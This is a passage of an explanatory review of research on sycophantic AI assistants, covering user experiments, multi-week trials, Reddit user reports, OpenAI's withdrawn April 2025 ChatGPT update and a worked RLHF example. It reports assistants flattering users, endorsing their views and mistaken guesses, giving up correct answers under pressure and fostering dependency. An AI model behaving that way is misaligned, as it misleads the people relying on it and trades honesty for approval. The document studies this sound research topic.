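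In a third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real past conflict of their own with an assistant for eight rounds. Some got an assistant that took their side about as often as commercial products do, and others got one that did not. The researchers steered people towards ambiguous conflicts with fairly low stakes, partly to avoid distressing them and partly because opinions about such conflicts can change.

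The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after flattering advice than after critical advice.

| Outcome (seven-point scales) | Imagined quarrel, tone varied | Imagined quarrel, supposed author varied | Own quarrel, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
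| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People rated the flattering assistant modestly higher on every measure. In the live chat, they rated its replies about 9% higher for quality and were 13% more inclined to use it again. Godfrey's students seemed more likeable to the people they flattered but no more competent, whereas the flattering assistant seemed both more likeable and more competent. One reason may be that the assistant flattered people through its advice. If you already suspected that you had handled a quarrel well, an assistant that agrees seems to have judged it correctly, whereas a student's compliment on your jumper is no evidence of competence.

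The advice changed people's opinions of themselves more than their opinions of the assistant. In the live chat, people who talked to the flattering assistant felt about one point more in the right, more than twice the gain in trust in its ability. The effect was even larger in the imagined quarrels, probably because participants knew only a short description of them. People discussing their own conflict remembered it and may have been arguing about it for months.

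In their messages to the other person, 75% of people who read critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read flattering advice. This may be partly because the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. However, participants did not have to send these messages, and their willingness to return was also only an intention.

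Cheng and colleagues looked for people who were immune to the flattery but found no obvious group. The effects remained after they accounted for demographics, personality and attitudes to AI. The effects were stronger for people who thought their adviser was objective and, in one experiment, for people who already thought well of AI. Many participants described the flattering assistant as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Shop assistants get the opposite reaction because customers start out expecting a sales pitch.

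Participants rated an adviser's integrity about a point higher when they were told it was human rather than AI, a larger difference than flattery made. But labelling the adviser as AI did not reduce flattery's effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to apologise. A warm, human-like tone made no difference to those judgments either. There was borderline evidence that flattery raised perceived integrity less when the advice had this tone.

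### Did people like the flattery or dislike the criticism?

The main weakness of these experiments is that they had no neutral assistant. They compared an adviser who said "you were right" with one who said "you were wrong", so the flattering assistant may have scored higher mostly because people dislike criticism. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that people often read "neutral" replies as mild approval. For example, if you explain why you stopped speaking to your sister and the assistant only suggests how to handle the family Christmas, it seems to accept your account.

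Some experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) include both a neutral and a challenging assistant to separate the effect of approval from the effect of disagreement.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The default version had no special instructions. An "objective" version was told to judge claims on their merits, disagree where appropriate, hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason, and stay respectful throughout. The other two were told to flatter the user, one mildly and one strongly. They assigned each of 200 people to one version and had them discuss whether social media companies should moderate content more, whether a four-day week should be standard, and whether governments should ban single-use plastics.

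People liked the objective assistant least. On five-point scales, they gave it an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default assistant. The biggest gap was in respect, where it scored 0.7 to 0.8 points below each of the others, although it was instructed to be respectful. The two flattering versions did no better than the default.

Extra flattery may have made little difference because the default assistant was already flattering, which left little room for more. In tests on standard question sets, it agreed with the user's stated opinion between 72% and 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. When a user said they really liked a piece of work, its feedback was more positive than its neutral feedback in 95% of the comparisons that had a winner, slightly higher than the figure for the versions instructed to flatter. The results therefore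 may not mean that people punish frankness but do not reward extra flattery.

The experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit, because each version had about 50 people and the default assistant's ratings were already close to the top of the scale. It cannot separate the effects of disagreement and manner either. The objective assistant may have sounded colder, and the researchers say they did not vary warmth independently of agreement.

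The title refers to a gap between accuracy and approval. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the assistants to accept wrong answers to factual questions. The objective version ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, the default 60%, and the strongly flattering version 9%. In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, Coelho and Hale found that people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value when asked what they expected from AI.

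But the participants never saw those wrong answers. They talked about plastics and the working week, matters of opinion where the flattering assistants had no correct answer to abandon. They couldn't tell which assistant would give in under pressure, so they rated the assistants on how they were treated. The result doesn't mean that people knowingly prefer inaccurate assistants.

Naveed and Fain also had 198 other people write two complaint emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revise them with feedback from one of the four assistants. People who used the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who used the mildly flattering one, but their final emails were no better when a language model graded them blind. Frank feedback therefore lowered approval in one experiment and had no measurable benefit in the other. Short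 emails are easy to write, though, and frankness would presumably help more with a bad business plan.

### Agreement looks like impartiality

An assistant that agrees with you may not seem to be flattering you. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 people in total, in which people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased.

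Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes a first experiment in which 1,083 Americans discussed gun control with a chatbot running on GPT-4o. The chatbot either affirmed their view, questioned it, or had no special instructions. A control group talked to a chatbot about owning cats and dogs. Participants rated their position on gun control and their certainty about it before and after the conversation. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

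Short conversations with the flattering chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain, while the disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the flattering chatbot and chose it over the disagreeable one. It also led them to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, even though a discussion of gun control gave them little reason to do so.

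The judgments of bias make sense if people treat their own opinion as the neutral position. Someone who believes the evidence favours gun control will think a chatbot that says so is reporting the evidence. Like Omar with his stories, a person who is sure of their politics expects an honest source to agree with them, so they have almost no reason to doubt a chatbot that does.

In the third experiment, with 1,183 people, the researchers separated two things that a flattering chatbot usually does at once. Some chatbots offered facts, while others only validated the participant or disagreed with them. Attitudes became more extreme and certain mainly because of one-sided facts, while people enjoyed the conversation mainly because of validation. A chatbot could therefore strengthen a person's opinion without complimenting them, by mentioning only the studies that support it. Those studies might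 all be real, so checking each one would not reveal the problem.

Naveed and Fain found less influence on opinions. Their participants changed their ratings in about 37% of discussions, and this hardly varied between assistants. Their experiment was much smaller, and people probably have less settled feelings about plastic packaging than about abortion. But people's confidence fell in 14% of discussions with the objective assistant, compared with 4% with the default one. This fits the finding that disagreeable chatbots make people less certain, although the overall difference between the four assistants narrowly missed statistical significance.

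As of January 2026, the work by Rathje and colleagues was a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed. Its comparison also has a problem somewhat like the one in Cheng's experiments. It mainly contrasts the flattering chatbot with one designed to question people's beliefs, which really is one-sided. People correctly judged that the questioning chatbot was biased, but they mistakenly thought the flattering one wasn't.

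### When praise makes agreement look false

People can become suspicious when agreement comes with a lot of praise. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) varied agreement and praise separately in an experiment with 224 people, who discussed self-driving cars with a GPT-4o chatbot for about six minutes. They chose the topic because opinion on it was fairly evenly divided, with 45% of people in a preliminary survey in favour and 40% against.

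Every chatbot began with a balanced overview and then asked for the participant's opinion. Some took the participant's side, so a participant who worried about safety heard only about the risks. Others kept presenting both sides. Half of the chatbots in each group praised the participant with phrases such as "That's an excellent point!", and the other half kept a neutral, professional tone.

Afterwards, participants rated the chatbot's authenticity on a seven-point scale, judging whether it had seemed artificial or insincere, or had pretended in order to please them. Higher scores mean it seemed more genuine.

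| Tone | Switched to the user's side | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made a complimentary chatbot seem less genuine and a neutral one more genuine. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept a single friendly signal, but when several come together, they draw on what they know about persuasion and start to suspect a strategy. An assistant that changes its mind without complimenting the user appears to have listened.

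This fits Jones's view that late agreement flatters more than constant agreement. The neutral chatbot was instructed to adjust its position to any argument, but one participant was sure it had come to agree with him because he was making good points. Another said that an AI may adjust its position if the user has valid arguments.

Participants who got both praise and agreement were more critical. Twenty-six of them wrote sceptical comments, which would be almost half the group if the four groups were equal. One compared the chatbot to a "yes man" whom nobody takes seriously. Others complained that it agreed with everything but added nothing. Some still enjoyed it, including a 69-year-old man who found it very warm and personable.

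The evidence is weaker than the reversal in the table makes it look. All four averages are close to the middle of the scale, so none of the chatbots seemed especially genuine or fake. With groups this small, neither difference between the columns would be convincing by itself. The statistical test supports only the claim that the effect of agreement depended on tone (p = 0.033), and that result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

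The praise was also barely noticeable. Participants rated the complimentary chatbots 4.97 out of 7 on traits such as being complimentary and friendly, and the neutral ones 4.81. Sun and Wang report this difference as significant, but 0.16 is small next to the standard error of 0.11 they give for each average. Perhaps the neutral chatbots also seemed quite friendly, or participants were too polite to rate them lower. In an earlier trial of the same instructions, the gap was 0.70.

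If the manipulation was weak, stronger praise might have a bigger effect, but something other than praise might also have caused the difference. The neutral chatbots used a more formal style, and a formal adviser who changes position may seem more thoughtful than a chatty one who does the same.

Flattery's effect on trust is less clear than its effect on authenticity. Using a statistical model, Sun and Wang estimated that praise combined with agreement reduced trust by making the chatbot seem less authentic. But they also found that praise made the chatbot feel more like a person, which raised trust, and that agreement reduced people's irritation, which raised their trust in the chatbot's reliability. An assistant that both praises and agrees could therefore gain as much trust from warmth and easy conversation as it loses by seeming insincere.

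Cheng's participants were less suspicious, perhaps because of how the conversations were designed. Sun and Wang's chatbots started out balanced and took the participant's side as soon as they heard it, so participants could see the change. Cheng's flattering assistant had only just heard about the quarrel, so it had no earlier position to abandon. Praise also fits more naturally into a conversation about a painful quarrel, where it can pass for sympathy, than into one about driverless cars, where being called wise for saying they might crash is harder to take seriously.

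Cheng similarly found that flattering advice gained less in perceived integrity when its tone was warm and human-like. The two studies covered different topics and used different measures, and both suggest that a plain manner makes agreement more believable, though the evidence in each is close to the threshold for statistical significance.

### When there is a right answer

In an early experiment, María Victoria Carro (2024, *Flattering to Deceive*) had people answer factual questions with the help of either standard ChatGPT or a version she had designed to be sycophantic. They had to use the assistant at first and could later choose whether to continue. People who had the sycophantic version said they trusted it less, and they relied on it less when they had the choice.

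Factual questions differ from advice about a quarrel because they have answers that people may know or can look up, so an assistant's mistake is visible when it endorses a wrong one. Like the weak stories that Nadia's friend praised, such a mistake exposes a flatterer quickly, and here that could happen within the session. The comparison assistant was also ordinary ChatGPT, which may have sometimes agreed with people and was not set up to contradict them, so the flatterer did not benefit from being compared with a hostile critic.

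However, a right answer helps only if the user can recognise it. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2026) studied novices who used chatbots on a technical problem. According to Naveed and Fain, the study showed that sycophantic help could keep people from correcting their misconceptions. If a chatbot tells a novice that a mistaken idea about a program is promising, the novice will keep working from it. An expert would recognise the bad advice but needs the assistant less.

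*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows how this can happen to someone who reasons perfectly well. Participants had to discover a hidden rule about numbers (they were all even) while working with chatbots that supplied further examples. The researchers argue that a sycophantic chatbot chooses examples that fit the user's guess, while the user assumes they come from the real rule.

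Suppose, as an invented example, that the numbers run from 1 to 100, the real rule is "even numbers" and the user guesses "multiples of four". There are 50 even numbers and 25 multiples of four, so any particular multiple of four has a 1 in 50 chance of coming up under the real rule, but would have a 1 in 25 chance if the guess were right. Each example that fits the guess therefore doubles the odds in its favour. After five such examples, the user should put the odds of the guess against the real rule at 32 times what they were at the start.

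The reasoning is correct, but the examples don't test the guess, because the chatbot would have supplied multiples of four whatever the real rule was. Five random even numbers would have been much more useful. Half of all even numbers aren't multiples of four, so the wrong guess would have only a 1 in 32 chance of fitting all five.

In the experiment, 29.5% of participants who saw random even numbers discovered the rule, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with the default version of GPT. The default version had no instructions to flatter users, but its effects were indistinguishable from those of a chatbot instructed to confirm the user's guess. The chatbots could have this effect without complimenting users or endorsing a false statement, because every example they gave fit the rule. This behavior is therefore unlikely to arouse the suspicion that Sun and Wang's participants felt towards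 a chatbot that praised them and changed sides.

Whether people can check an answer depends on the subject, what they know and when they learn it. Carro's participants could test the assistant's answers while deciding whether to trust it. Someone trying to discover a rule may never see the example that would disprove their guess. In a quarrel, the closest thing to a right answer is how the other person reacts, and Cheng's participants rated the assistant before they could see that reaction.

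## How do judgments of a flattering assistant change over weeks of use?

Cheng's participants rated an assistant within minutes of getting its advice. Someone who uses ChatGPT most days has weeks to notice that it always takes their side, and to grow fond of it. People often claim that such a user will enjoy the flattery at first and later lose trust.

The most direct test is in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues, including Cheng (2026). They ran five studies between January and April 2026. Four lasted a single session, and the other followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks.

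### Twelve conversations in three weeks

The researchers randomly assigned each person a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or none. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and style. The flattering one affirmed the user's views and reasoning. The neutral one offered several perspectives without taking a side. Because language models tend to agree with users, a second pass removed any remaining approval from its replies. The challenging one pointed out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. Cheng's experiments had no neutral assistant.

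People with an assistant had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each. They chose from 16 topics in which someone had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers picked these situations because automatic approval could do real harm. The assistants remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. The group without AI only filled in surveys at the start and end.

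| Measure | Flattering compared with neutral assistant | Change over three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the assistant | Higher | Rose with both, faster with the flattering one |
| Mood after the conversation | Better | Flat or slightly down |
| Certainty about one's own view | No clear difference | Flat or slightly down |
| Helpfulness of the conversation | Higher | No rise |
| Intention to act on the advice | Higher | No rise |

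Of these ratings, only feeling understood rose. The assistant kept no memory of people between conversations, so the rise can't have come from it learning about them. Perhaps they learned how to explain their problems to it, or became more comfortable doing so. The rise was small, and some of it was unrelated to flattery, because users of the neutral assistant also came to feel more understood.

The flattering assistant also kept its lead in helpfulness and mood, so 12 rounds of approval didn't put people off. People could tell how their assistant behaved, since their ratings at the end of how much it had validated and challenged them matched how it was designed to behave. But people can notice that an assistant supports them without thinking its support is unearned.

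The main results don't include ratings of how much people trusted the assistant or how accurate they thought it was. Ibrahim and colleagues did ask about trust in AI advice beforehand, and found that the main effects didn't depend on it, on the strength of people's social ties or on how agreeable they were. The measures closest to credibility are helpfulness and the intention to act on the advice. Both were higher for the flattering assistant, although someone might call a conversation helpful because it cheered them up.

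Three weeks of flattery did not significantly raise how people rated themselves against the average person, or make them less humble about their own views. Rathje and colleagues, by contrast, found that short political conversations with a flattering chatbot inflated self-ratings. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that one flattering conversation about a conflict did not make people blame the other person more than a neutral one did. Some of the effect in Cheng's experiments may therefore have come from the critical assistant making people doubt themselves. The two teams asked different questions, though, so their results don't strictly conflict.

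### Friends start to compare badly

Each week, the researchers asked people how inclined they were to take a personal problem to their assistant and, separately, to close friends and family. People still preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale for users of the flattering assistant than for users of the neutral one. This difference mostly emerged within the first few conversations and then persisted.

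A statistical analysis suggests that the gap narrowed mainly because people felt understood, not because the assistant made them surer of themselves. Such analyses are weaker evidence than the random assignment itself because they depend on correlations between ratings from the same people.

Users of the flattering assistant were also less satisfied with their real-world social contacts, at 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 for the neutral group. They spent no less time with other people and felt no less understood by them. However, the neutral group felt 0.56 points less understood by the assistant than by the people in their lives, while the flattering group felt only 0.13 points less understood. The researchers think friends seemed less satisfying because the assistant made users feel almost as understood as their friends did. The drop in satisfaction was about a fifth of a standard deviation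 on a measure the researchers had labelled exploratory in advance, so the result needs repeating.

Three of the shorter studies help explain the comparison. In the first, 228 people described a problem and said they wanted care and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted information equally from both. In the second, another 391 people talked to either a flattering or a neutral assistant, and the flattering one did better on care and reassurance but no better on information. In the third, which had 592 people, those who had just talked to the flattering assistant expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend or relative understand, and they felt less need to discuss the problem again.

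The flattering assistant gained in perceived warmth but not in the perceived quality of its information. Cheng's flattering adviser also gained in perceived competence, but only compared with a critical adviser.

### Choosing the flatterer

In the last study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three unlabeled assistants, in random order, and then chose one to continue with. Of these people, 54.6% chose the flattering assistant, compared with the one-third expected by chance.

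People who chose the flattering assistant tended to say it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

In the experiments by Cheng and Rathje, by contrast, people described flattering assistants as objective or unbiased. Most of those participants used only one assistant. Someone who has just had another assistant question their account of a quarrel can compare the two, and may see that the flattering one is less impartial. Many people apparently prefer it anyway. But they chose after only three turns with each assistant, so their choice is closer to a short rating than to a judgment formed over weeks.

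### Assistants that act like friends

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied how much the assistant tried to build a relationship with the user. A relationship-seeking assistant jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and shows a personal interest in them.

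Relationship-seeking is different from flattery, which concerns the user's merits or opinions. An assistant that claims it has been looking forward to hearing about your job interview is seeking a relationship, while one that calls your rambling answers brilliant is flattering you. Either can occur without the other, as when a good friend tells you that your answers were poor, but in language models they tend to go together. When Kirk and colleagues ran a standard test for sycophancy, the average score rose from 36.9% for the most distant version of their model to 88.6% for the most relationship-seeking. The versions in the month-long trial were slightly less extreme, but flattery probably varied there too, and the trial can't separate the effects of flattery from those of relationship-seeking.

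The researchers changed the assistant's behaviour by adding a direction to the numbers inside an openly available model (Meta's Llama 3.1), the same technique that Vennemeyer and colleagues applied to praise. They could set the strength anywhere from −1 (most distant) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (most relationship-seeking). In tests, simulated user requests to act differently barely affected models altered this way, but greatly changed models that were only following written instructions.

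The researchers could then plot a dose-response curve. People found the assistant most engaging, and were most attached to it, at about +0.5, and they liked it less at +1. This resembles Gordon's finding that subtle ingratiation works better than the obvious kind. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 sits at about +0.28, not far below the peak.

The next table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the distant ones on scales from 0 to 100.

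| Measure | Average advantage of relationship-seeking versions | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the assistant was | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Steady |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with relationship-seeking versions |

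The narrowing gap in ratings only partly supports the common claim that an assistant's charm wears off. Over the month, the relationship-seeking versions lost about three points out of 100, and the distant ones gained slightly more. Roughly half of the narrowing therefore came from people warming to an assistant that had seemed cold. First-session ratings exaggerated the advantage of a friendly manner partly because people hadn't yet got used to a distant one. In Naveed and Fain's single-session experiment, people rated a frank assistant lowest for respect, and that rating might also have risen with time. But Kirk's distant versions were formal, and frank disagreement may be harder to get used to.

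The helpfulness ratings also count against the common claim. If people had come to distrust the friendly assistant, they should have found it less helpful, and on average they didn't. Helpfulness ratings did differ, however, between the half of participants who talked about personal and emotional matters and the half who talked about British politics. Personal conversations were more likeable at first, but their helpfulness ratings declined relative to the political ones and were about four points lower across the month.

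### Enjoying it less and missing it more

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish enjoying something from wanting more of it, because a heavy smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. Kirk and colleagues suggest that something similar, though milder, happened here. Over the month, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but felt sadder at parting from them, and people who had used them were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

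At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to their assistant, and 44% did. That was about twice the rate in a parallel study where people had only one conversation, although the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

Enjoyment and wanting rose together for 45.2% of participants, but for 23.0%, wanting rose while enjoyment fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a relationship-seeking version instead of a distant one. The term "dependency" sounds alarming for what may be small changes in a few ratings. Most of the increase in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and people are often a little sad when something they did every day ends.

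The result still matters for judging flattery because it shows that whether people return to an assistant is not a reliable sign of what they think of it. A company that sees users coming back every day might infer that they like the product more each week, when some of them may like it less.

### Why feeling understood rose in one trial and fell in the other

Participants felt more understood as the weeks went by in Ibrahim's trial, but less understood in Kirk's. Flattery might be expected to matter most on this measure.

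The two studies used different questions and tasks. Ibrahim's participants rated feeling understood after conversations about personal dilemmas. Kirk's participants answered at the end of each week, on a measure that also covered feeling connected to the assistant. Half of them had spent the week discussing government policy with a model that argued for one side, and it is hard to keep feeling understood in a daily political debate.

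The effect of flattery may also last longer than that of friendliness. An assistant that affirms your reasoning about a new problem has to respond to that problem, so its approval varies a little each time. Claims of affection are more repetitive, and by the fifteenth conversation a user may have learned that the assistant says such things to everyone. Zhao and Epley's daily compliments, each of them new, kept their effect for a week. No experiment has compared flattery and friendliness directly, so the idea that flattery lasts longer is still a guess.

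Repeated use alone can make people warm to an assistant. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people asked an assistant for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version of the assistant had no information about the person, one had summaries of earlier conversations, and one had the person's answers to a survey. Over the five days, people came to feel closer to all three versions and to find them more competent and useful, at about the same rate.

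The rise in perceived competence matters because competence is part of credibility, which the other two trials did not measure directly. People apparently came to think the assistant more capable without any test of its advice. But Akbulut and colleagues did not vary flattery, so their results don't show whether a flattering assistant would gain more or less in perceived competence than a frank one.

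They also found that people became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in the group whose assistant had survey answers. The researchers suggest that an assistant drawing on a file of personal data feels more like a machine and so is less of a substitute for a friend.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, found a similar shift in a 28-day trial conducted with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants' preferences moved from people towards AI, but only when the conversations became personal. Fang and others had published different results from the same trial in 2025.

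In two shorter experiments by the same researchers, people talked about an emotional experience for five minutes with either a supportive chatbot or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the chatbot said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to the stranger. One conversation made a large difference, which fits how early the effect on advice-seeking appeared in Ibrahim's trial. But the experiments compared the chatbot only with a stranger, so they don't show how an assistant would compare with someone close to them, such as a sister.

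### Users who say the praise became worthless

Outside the laboratory, some users describe almost exactly what the common claim predicts. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made on Reddit's ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. Some users complained that ChatGPT validated whatever they said, so its feedback meant nothing and they no longer knew which answers to believe. ChatGPT's praise had convinced one user that a project would succeed, and the user gave the project up after realising that the praise meant little.

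Users found several ways to test the assistant. One who relied on ChatGPT for a startup gave it weak business ideas and found that it supported those too. Others asked a rival assistant the same question, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they changed the wording. These tests work for the same reason that a story known to be weak quickly exposed Nadia's friend.

Some users who stopped believing the praise told ChatGPT to challenge them, and one learned to skip the compliments and read the content. That user still found the assistant useful despite not believing the praise, and a single "trust" rating would not capture both judgments. Others moved to a competitor, or kept ChatGPT for practical tasks but stopped confiding in it.

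Many users liked the sycophancy. People dealing with trauma, depression or isolation valued an assistant that accepted them without judgment, and several compared it to a good therapist. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy, about 9.5% expressed serious concern and 1.3% was about trust. These figures are very rough because they come from word counts, so a post that used a gloomy word about something else could count as a complaint.

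The study also can't show how common it is to lose trust. The researchers searched for posts using any of 73 terms related to sycophancy, so the posts they collected came from people who had noticed the behaviour and cared enough to write about it. Someone who enjoyed the praise and never questioned it had little reason to post. The researchers also did not follow individual users over time, so they relied on what people remembered about their earlier trust. ChatGPT changed during this period too, and some users blamed a particular version, so part of what looks like growing suspicion of one assistant may be a reaction to a new version.

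### What the paid trials leave out

The trials have the opposite problem, because they paid people to continue who might otherwise have tired of the assistant's approval and stopped using it. Ibrahim's participants earned about $12 an hour and a $10 bonus for completing all 12 conversations, and 84.3% completed them. Kirk's participants earned £12 an hour plus bonuses.

A trial that pays people to return keeps some who would otherwise have quit, so their low ratings count towards the average. A company that surveys only its current users misses the opinions of those who left in disgust. But the trial can't show how many people would have quit without payment, and leaving may be the main way ordinary users express distrust.

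*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional AI characters, and 439 of them answered a second questionnaire about a year later. Of those 439, 108 no longer used chatbots at all. Nobody knows how many of the 743 who did not reply had also stopped. The researchers link continued companionship with chatbots to less contact with people and, through that, to lower well-being. They did not ask specifically about flattery.

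Participants in the trials also seldom saw the results of the advice they received. If an assistant approves of ending a friendship, three weeks is rarely long enough to find out whether that was a mistake, and the trials did not link ratings to outcomes. Like Nadia before the editors read her stories, participants had plenty of praise and no independent check on it.

When people can see an AI's results, their trust depends at least partly on those results. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) describes research in which people repeatedly made legal decisions with an AI's help. Their trust changed with its accuracy and the timing of its errors. But in a field study of logistics professionals, trust grew even though they recognised that the system was imperfect.

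A warm manner may help an assistant keep users' trust even when they have a daily record to check. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), people trying to get more exercise talked to a coaching chatbot and rated it every week, some for three weeks or longer. They trusted an empathetic version more than a plain one, and ratings improved modestly but inconsistently with repeated use. Empathy differs from flattery, since a coach can sympathise about a missed walk without pretending the week went well. But a flattering assistant is often warm too, and users may credit it with the same good intentions.

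Early enthusiasm may protect an assistant in a similar way. The ethnographic study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) observed people whose appreciation of conversational AI surged when they first found that it let them do more. After that, its errors seemed to have little effect on their opinion of it. If this is common, a flattering assistant may be more likely to lose a user for good by making an obvious mistake on the first day than by making the same mistake after a month of pleasant and useful conversations.

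## Why did user ratings miss the flattery in the ChatGPT update of April 2025?

In April 2025, OpenAI used ratings similar to those in the last section's trials to decide which version of ChatGPT hundreds of millions of people would get. The users who tried the new version before its release liked it, but two days after the release, the company decided to withdraw it because it was too flattering.

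### Four days in April

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began updating GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. After watching user feedback over the weekend, it reduced the flattery late on Sunday night by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

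According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. When one user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

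The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and newer data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Before release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions instead of live users, on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The results generally looked good. None of the evaluations that informed the launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles discouraged it. OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which it looked at thumbs ratings, choices between two answers shown side by side, and how much people used the product. Four employees told the Times that users preferred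 the new version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

Some expert testers, who chat with each new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", disagreed and thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps the channel wasn't a formal part of the testing.

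OpenAI therefore had good numbers and a few uneasy experts, and it launched because of the numbers. It later called this "the wrong call".

### How a thumbs-up changes the model

To train a language model on ratings, a developer first asks people to compare answers or click a thumb. It uses these ratings to fit a reward model, a program that predicts how highly people would rate any answer. The language model then writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight it gives each one affects the result.

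Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically how a slight bias among raters can become a strong habit in the model. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training.) A common way to turn comparisons into rewards is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards for the two answers. Suppose a user states a false belief, and 60% of the time raters prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it. The reward for agreeing is then higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

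In an idealised version of the training, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where β measures how hard the developer optimises for reward. If the model agreed with the false belief 20% of the time before training, its behaviour changes like this:

| Optimisation strength (β) | Answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
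| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

The raters are no more biased in the last row than in the first. The model learns to give the answer they usually prefer, even when they prefer it only 60% of the time.

The effect also depends on how the model answered before training. If it had agreed with the false belief once in a thousand answers, a β of 5 would still leave it agreeing less than 1% of the time. This suggests that flattery will be most common on questions where the model didn't already strongly favor one answer, such as whether a user's short story is good.

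The same calculation shows how an extra signal could turn a fall in agreement into a rise. Suppose OpenAI's main signal lowered the score for agreeing with a false belief by 0.3, and the thumbs signal raised it by 0.4. With β at 3, training on the main signal alone would cut agreement from 20% to about 9%, while training on both would raise it to about 25%. OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, so these numbers only illustrate its explanation.

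The A/B test was unlikely to catch the mistake because it used much the same information as the training. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on their clicks will flatter more and then do well in a test that counts clicks. Such a test can show that the training worked without showing that the developer was training for the right thing.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

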